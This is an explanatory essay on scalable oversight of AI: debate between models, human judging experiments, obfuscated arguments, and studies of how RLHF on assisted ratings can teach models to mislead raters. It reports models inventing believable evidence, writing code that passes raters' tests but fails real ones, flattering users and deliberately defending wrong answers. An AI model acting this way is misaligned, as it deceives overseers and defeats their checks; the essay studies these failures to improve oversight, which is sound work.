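In a debate about whether Juliet dies of the potion, the first assistant argues that she does and quotes her parents and Paris mourning her. The second quotes her in the tomb, asking the friar where Romeo is, and then her line "O happy dagger". The first assistant has no passage that reconciles these lines with its claim, so the rater rejects the claim. The first assistant could try to change the question by arguing that the potion caused her death indirectly, since Romeo would otherwise have lived. The rater would then have to decide what "dies of the potion" means, which they can't settle by quoting the play.

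An opponent also makes the absence of counterevidence informative again. The rater doesn't need to know what evidence the first assistant left out, because the second assistant has read the play and is rewarded for presenting it. This is most useful for claims about the whole text, such as that Juliet never tells her parents she is married. If a capable opponent can't find a counterexample, the claim is probably true.

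Earlier, the logic of assisted rating was that an output *x* should survive every objection *y*. Debate adds a reply *z* to the objection, and can continue for more rounds:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z.\ \varphi(x, y, z)$$

The rater follows only one line of argument, which the debaters choose from all the possible ones. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit, and the same method would work for counting words in a play. Suppose the first assistant says how many times "banished" occurs in the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet*, and gives a separate count for each half. If the total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. The second assistant picks a half with a wrong count, the first splits that half in the same way, and after at most 15 splits they disagree about a single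 word, which the rater can check to settle the dispute.

In complexity theory terms, a judge who can check only short steps can use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Without an opposing debater, the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it shows what debate could achieve in principle.

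### The image experiment

The 2018 paper tested a very simple version in which an image classifier acted as the judge. Both debaters saw a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show, so the dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by showing selective evidence.

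| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures show how often the judge got the digit right. The judge was right much more often when the liar had to commit to one digit in advance, because the liar could no longer change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. The liar won if any of the nine wrong digits could beat the honest debater, so the improvement didn't come only from giving the judge fewer digits to choose from.

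The dishonest debater found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a 5 wasn't an 8, the honest debater needed to show the blank space where the 8 would have had another stroke. A debater who can only quote passages has similar trouble showing that something is absent from a text.

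### Debates in front of people

The main experiments with people used multiple-choice questions about short stories, mostly science fiction, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for each answer and select quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a rater chose their answer. The 194 raters had 90 seconds with each story, and the stories averaged about 5,000 words. Some raters saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made raters more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

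One possible reason was that the two writers never responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. The 16 raters, chosen for their performance in a pilot, still did no better with arguments than with quotations alone.

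In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), raters judged answers to questions about a story they could not read themselves. Debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued for opposing answers and could show short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Raters could ask questions and decided when to end the session. In other sessions, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with a single adviser, although raters in the debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

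*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program selected the most persuasive. A tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human raters reached 88% accuracy with debate, close to the 89% people had achieved on such questions after reading the stories.

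| Experiment | Raters' access to the story | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of arguments | 90 seconds | 72–74% (quotations for both answers) | 68–72% |
| Arguments and counterarguments | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (quotations for both answers) | 72.2% |
| Human debaters | None | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters | None | 80% (one adviser) | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters | None | 78% (one adviser), 60% (no help) | 88% |

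The ranges in the first row cover questions whose wrong answers were selected in different ways. Raters who had only the story scored 63–70% on these questions. In the second row, raters could also abstain, so the remaining responses include abstentions as well as wrong answers.

### Why the results differ

Differences in what debate was compared with explain much of the disagreement. In both experiments where debate failed, the comparison group already had quotations for both answers, so those raters had the opposing evidence that a debate is supposed to supply. They could also look at the story. The later experiments compared debate with an adviser who presented one side and was wrong half the time. The results are therefore compatible with the idea that raters benefit from seeing evidence for both sides and gain little from the arguments around it. This would also fit Jain and colleagues'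 finding that two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt raters.

The later studies can't confirm this explanation because neither showed a group both sides' quotations without the arguments. Arguments may matter more when raters can't look at the source. A quotation from an unfamiliar story can be hard to interpret unless somebody explains who is speaking and why the quotation matters.

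The chance to ask questions seems less important. Khan and colleagues found that raters were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or just read a finished transcript.

Selective evidence can mislead a rater who has only one adviser. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes made with a single adviser, the rater never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In debates, an opponent could supply that evidence. But the most common problem, found in 46% of the mistakes in debates, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, including some of the same mistakes, the rater missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. So an opponent helps only if it finds the right passage and the rater pays attention to it.

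One honest adviser may still be as good as a debate. Dishonest human advisers deceived raters 40% of the time, so the overall accuracy of 74% implies that raters with honest advisers were right about 88% of the time. By these figures, debate is more accurate than a single adviser only if the adviser argues for the wrong answer more than about 14% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because raters who knew their adviser was usually right would presumably trust it more, even when it was wrong.

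Debate also has less to offer when the adviser is bad at deceiving people. When GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer in the 2023 study, raters were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Raters may have noticed that it was lying because it lied poorly. Khan and colleagues varied the skill of their models in tests with AI judges. As the models became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with debate. This is encouraging for the future of debate, but the models had all been trained in ways that favor honesty, and the researchers didn't know whether the result would hold for a model trying to deceive.

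These results also depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and a rater who couldn't see the text would have no way to tell.

### Debates about real claims

People have prior beliefs about many claims in a research report, unlike an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using raters from two groups with different beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, and the advice tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

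*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also supports debate, at least for people. Its experiment with people compared debate against both a single adviser and group discussion, including a version in which a person deliberated with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of two statements.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its method helps separate the effect of evidence from the effect of presentation. Each turn of a debate has fixed facts and a fixed conclusion, and a separate plan controls how the wording connects them. If people change their verdicts when only the wording changes, the evidence can't be the reason.

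Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a true objection may fail if it relies on something that both debaters accept but the rater doesn't. They suggested using several raters, training them, or identifying the kinds of questions where people judge debates badly.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even an unbiased rater needs the opposing debater to find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (also available as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*) reported in 2020 on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The tests exposed several problems that the researchers could fix by changing the rules, but they couldn't fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. According to the post, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that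 is very hard to locate.

Suppose a research report supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which each step looks reasonable. The opposing assistant can tell from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can't tell which step fails. If the rater requires a specific flaw, the assistant defending the false conclusion wins. If the rater accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, a dishonest assistant can use it against any long argument that is correct. Neither rule works because the rater can't tell these two situations apart.

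This is unlikely with a factual claim about *Romeo and Juliet*, because an assistant can search the whole play for the decisive passage. Almost all the evidence that debate helps people comes from similar tasks, where the answer is in a text short enough for the debaters to read. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that debate helps people judge arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

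Theorists have tried to design debates in which honesty doesn't require an impractical amount of computation. In the original theory, the honest debater might need an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

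This doesn't remove the problem for every task. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to write its reasoning briefly in a form another AI can judge, while a version simple enough for a person would be too long to produce. Dividing the short version into smaller questions until a person can answer one may not solve this, because a dishonest debater can choose a division that hides the error again.

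According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a misleading argument can take little effort to make, while finding its flaw requires solving a very hard problem. Its researchers propose prover-estimator debate to address this. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The estimator no longer has to say which one is false. In the 100-step example, it could give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being right.

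However, a correct argument with 100 essential steps would look just as doubtful. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities change slightly. A true claim might have no such argument, so an honest prover could fail to establish it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but a rater judging a long report would be left with many unresolved claims.

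### Letting the rater choose what to check

Another way to limit selective evidence is to let the person choose some of it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person's own checks of one AI's answer can guarantee a low error rate. They base their model on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

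The main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Before asking the AI anything, the organizer lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. The organizer then draws requirements at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The AI can't steer the organizer away from a conflict, because it doesn't choose which requirements are checked.

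Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

and the chance that it passes *n* checks is at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. If the person accepts the claim only once this number is below a target such as 5%, they will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, however cleverly the AI answers.

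The number of checks can be very large. With 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, so *q* is 0.99. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly, $\bar{q}$ is 0.991, and the schedule has to pass 332 checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the conflict at most 1% of the time, if the 90% figure holds for every check. A longer review also makes the organizer more likely to reject a correct schedule by mistake. The guaranteed chance of performing all 332 checks without an error is practically zero, although many errors might do no harm.

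The method works better when each check can expose a large share of errors. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying a matrix product that take the same total effort. Doing the whole multiplication by hand lets a wrong answer through up to 6.2% of the time, because people make slips. Running five small random tests lets one through at most 3.3% of the time. These figures are based on assumptions about how often people make mistakes, and nobody has yet tested the method with people.

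A rater can also draw scenes from the play at random. Five scenes follow the one where Juliet drinks the potion, so a scene drawn at random from these has a one-in-five chance of being the one where she wakes, whichever passages the assistant would rather show. Reading all five would be quicker than drawing repeatedly. For a web-based research report, there is no complete list of relevant sources to draw from. The rater can sample the report's citations at random, but this won't reveal a study that the report left out.

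Questions without a known chance of exposing an error provide no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested one AI questioning another without the prescribed random checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet knew it was facing a smaller model. The pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test on which Sonnet gave its own answers. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's initially wrong answers unchanged, but only 25% of its initially right ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

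## Training a model on the ratings of assisted people

Most experiments with assisted raters measure how well people judge outputs from a fixed model, but in training the model changes in response to the ratings. Assisted raters who catch 90% of the errors in a model's summaries before training may catch far fewer once training has rewarded the model for summaries they rate highly.

The worry about assisted ratings is an argument in three steps:

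1. Training makes the answering model produce more of whatever assisted raters approve.
2. Raters and their assistant overlook some of the same errors.
3. So training can make those errors more common while ratings rise.

### Which errors training removes

An invented calculation shows when the conclusion holds. Suppose that 60% of a model's summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* are accurate. Another 20% contain an error that assisted raters usually catch, such as Tybalt surviving his fight with Romeo. The last 20% contain one they usually miss, such as Romeo buying the poison for Juliet, because the assistant misreads the same ambiguous line as the answering model. Developers keep the approved summaries and train the model to imitate them. If $s_i$ is the share of summaries of one kind and $a_i$ is how often raters approve that kind, its new share is

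$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\,a_i}{\sum_j s_j\,a_j}$$

| Kind of summary | Share before | Approved by raters | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| Error that raters usually catch | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Error that raters usually miss | 20% | 80% | 21% |

Training raises approval from 75% to 90% and also improves accuracy. But the kinds of errors that raters tend to miss become slightly more common, and now account for almost nine-tenths of the flawed summaries. As a result, raters catch 28% of flawed summaries instead of 55%, even though their skills and their assistant haven't changed. A developer who relied on the catch rate from before training would be much too confident in the ratings afterwards.

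With more rounds, the missed errors would slowly become less common, because raters approve accurate summaries more often than summaries with these errors. The errors would keep spreading if raters approved summaries containing them more often than accurate ones, say 97% of the time. The model might also be unable to produce an accurate answer. If half its answers to a very hard question contained one kind of error and half contained the other, one round would raise approval from 45% to 72% with every answer still wrong. This calculation leaves out errors that the starting model never made but that can emerge during reinforcement learning.

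### What people approve

People may approve of an answer simply because it has links and quotations, which are supposed to help raters reward accuracy. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and chose the better answer. The researchers fitted the votes with the same kind of formula that turns reward-model scores into preferences, adding terms for features of the answers.

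| Feature of the answer | Estimated effect on preference |
|---|---|
| Greater length | +0.33 |
| More citations | +0.21 |
| More citations that support their claims | +0.29 |
| More irrelevant citations | +0.27 |
| More citations that contradict their claims | Not significant |

With an effect of 0.27, a one-unit difference between two answers on the researchers' normalized scale shifts an otherwise even choice to about 57% to 43%. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra approval as supporting ones.

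This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been more thorough in other ways. An AI pipeline sorted the citations into the three types, and it did so for only about 800 conversations. There may have been too few contradictory citations to measure an effect, so the lack of one doesn't establish that people failed to notice them.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions and rate their trust in ChatGPT's short answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either search results for the answer or pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

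Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The effect of random citations was 0.27 points smaller, so answers with them scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a rough calculation from the sample size suggests that this small difference could be due to chance. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

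People checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and "checking" meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. Those who checked trusted the answer less, perhaps because doubt had made them check. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not significant). Seeing the address may therefore be enough to remove the trust gained from an irrelevant link, but people check so rarely that a model trained on these ratings would usually still benefit from adding one.

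Neither study trained a model on its ratings, but other evidence suggests that models trained on ratings learn such preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on their preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of the truth. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

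### The 2024 training experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether training makes errors harder to spot. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

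The reading task used one reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and another trained on general votes on chatbot answers. Programs received a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments.

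| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves were hardly more accurate. For the reading task with general votes, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness.

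The raters did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more believable invented evidence. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support those answers, which misled even people who checked. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program from before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

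When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the set-up caused much of the effect. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. So the answering model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it.

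Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general votes using a newer model. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, and had the answering model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't rerun the tests with people or either of the other two versions. The programming task had similar flaws, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

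Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long source either. But the 2024 paper had not mentioned this and had presented its training as standard practice.

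The critique reinterprets the experiment more than it refutes it. The model learned to persuade when it could seldom find the right answer and the reward could not depend on the source, but it learned to answer correctly when both it and the rater had the source. This is encouraging for assisted evaluation, because a good assistant shows the rater the relevant parts of the source. It is less encouraging for questions that are too hard for the answering model or that no source can settle.

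### Training on ratings that people made with help

Some newer work does train models on ratings that people produced with an AI's help. For *RoboJudge* (2026), an AI judge of generated videos, the researchers averaged scores proposed by three models. People corrected the averages and wrote notes on what they saw, which GPT-5.5 rewrote as reasoning to train the judge on. This made it cheaper to label a large training set. But the raters saw a proposed score from the start, the kind of help that led to over-reliance in the Google DeepMind experiment. Whenever they accepted that score unchanged, the judge was trained on the three models' average.

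In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labelled which of two answers was better, and people corrected a selected 6% to 7% of the data. Models trained on this data had a higher win rate than models trained on entirely human labels. However, a win rate measures which answers a judge prefers, so it can miss errors that the judge doesn't notice.

The closest study of this kind of training uses an AI judge in place of people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds a second model as an opponent in training on AI feedback, and finds that this reduces reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well). In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the second model for convincing the judge of the correct verdict on a solution. The model improved only slowly, which they took as a sign that persuading the judge of the truth was difficult.

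None of these studies made the comparison that would settle the question, which is to train one copy of a model on assisted ratings and another on unaided ratings, then have experts with plenty of time count the errors in each copy's outputs.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The second step of the argument is that raters and assistants share blind spots. People and AI do seem to find some of the same cases hard, since unaided raters in the Google DeepMind study did worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

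Researchers have measured the overlap between models in much more detail. This overlap matters because the assistant and the answering model are both language models. It makes OpenAI's 2022 warning about amplified biases more serious, because an answering model that shares the assistant's biases doesn't have to learn to exploit them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checked whether three language models repeated 84 confident errors made by one AI judge.

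| Measurement | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, 71 models (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| The same, for 349 models on another set of questions | 42% | 13% |
| Nine judges agree unanimously and are wrong (Kohli) | 9.1% of unanimous verdicts | 0.02% |
| Language models repeat another judge's confident error (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) | 218 of 252 verdicts | 120.7 |

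Not all of this overlap reflects a blind spot. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would pick the same ones fairly often. Some labels are also debatable. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people, and deliberately included many sentences on which those people disagreed.

Kohli also calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number is

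$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six on the same kinds of question. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. AI judges also favored models that resembled them. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All these tests used short answers or verdicts, so the overlap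 on long reports could be larger or smaller.

### When the answering model knows more

If the answering model is more accurate than both the rater and the assistant, training can penalize its correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as a mistake. The judges also overrated weaker models, whose mistakes they often shared. In the earlier calculation, accurate summaries would then receive less approval than summaries with a familiar error, and each round would make the error more common.

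If the rater and the assistant both believe that Juliet dies of the potion, the rater would prefer a summary that repeats this common mistake to one that correctly says she stabs herself. The answering model could still earn the higher rating for the correct summary by quoting the last scene, because the rater can read the text.

No passage can show whether a forecast, or a proposal for an untried experiment, is right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Other studies typically find correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An assistant's agreement with the answering model would therefore be very weak evidence that the answer is right. Developers can score forecasts once the events have happened, but that may take years, and some questions never get an answer.

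A model can nevertheless learn from a weaker supervisor and overtake it. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, smaller models trained for the task labeled questions with about 79% accuracy. Training on those labels raised the average accuracy of larger models from 75.1% to about 82%. The larger models improved most when their mistakes differed most from those of the smaller models. But they learned by imitating labels on questions with definite answers. The danger of persuasive errors arises when a model instead searches for outputs that its supervisor will approve.

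### The case for and against

Defenders of assisted ratings can point out that unaided ratings create the same pressure and leave more errors unpenalized. In the invented calculation, if a better assistant let raters catch half of the hard errors instead of a fifth, the share of summaries with these errors would fall to 14% after one round instead of rising to 21%. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues also suggests that a model will learn to be accurate if accuracy is achievable and accurate outputs get a higher reward.

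Defenders don't need the method to work forever. OpenAI said in 2022 that it wanted models good enough to do alignment research and help align their successors. It expected that narrower models with roughly human-level abilities could do this research, and that evaluating the research would be much easier than producing it.

Critics can reply that assistance may make ratings more accurate but worse for training. For example, unaided raters might choose the worse of two summaries 30% of the time, but at random, so that their mistakes mostly cancel out. If an assistant cut the error rate to 20% but every rater then made the same mistakes, the reward model would learn those mistakes.

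Training also removes the errors that would have alerted the developers. Wen and colleagues point out that a convincing answer may fool developers who check a few examples, just as it fooled the raters.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether assisted people still rate accurate outputs above the most convincing inaccurate ones late in training. They probably do for events in a play, but this is much less certain for research proposals. Developers can test it on tasks with reliable reference labels, as long as they use outputs from the trained model.

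### Safeguards

Planted errors show whether raters are paying attention and can find a known kind of mistake, but they are less informative about mistakes that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, such a detector had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the 2024 experiment. Raters may likewise be good at catching errors that a contractor invented but poor at catching those that survived thousands of rounds of selection. Developers could reduce this problem by having experts find errors in the trained model's approved outputs, then planting those errors in later tests.

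This depends on audits by experts who take no part in the training ratings. The experts should have the full source and no tight time limit, and should sample at random from approved outputs, because those contain the errors that raters missed. If 5% of approved outputs contain a hidden error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the experts recognize only half of such errors, the sample has to be about twice as large. That is practical for short summaries, but research reports with hundreds of claims would take far longer.

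The audit also has to stay separate from training. If developers repeatedly adjust training until the audit score improves, the model will start to fit the auditors' blind spots as well. Even experts miss many errors, as the specialists did when they checked research reports on their own.

Using an assistant from another developer is easy but seems to help only a little. In Kohli's test, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. By the formula above, two judges from the same developer are equivalent to 1.39 independent judges, and two from different developers are equivalent to 1.44. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. The difference between same-developer and cross-developer pairs was larger on a second task, where the judges chose the better of two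 answers, so the benefit may vary.

It would be better to measure which assistants make different mistakes from the answering model, then choose one of these that is accurate enough. An independent company's assistant might still be useful if one developer's training had introduced an unusual bias. Averages over many models would not reveal such a bias.

### What laboratories report

The leading laboratories have published more about tools for assisted rating than about its effects on trained models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes showing raters AI critiques, which can point out mistakes, as "a natural approach" to improving their performance. It also discusses Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model critiques and revises outputs according to written rules, so that AI feedback replaces some human ratings.

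*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments as evidence that critiques help. The people in those experiments reviewed code from a model that was not being trained on their reviews.
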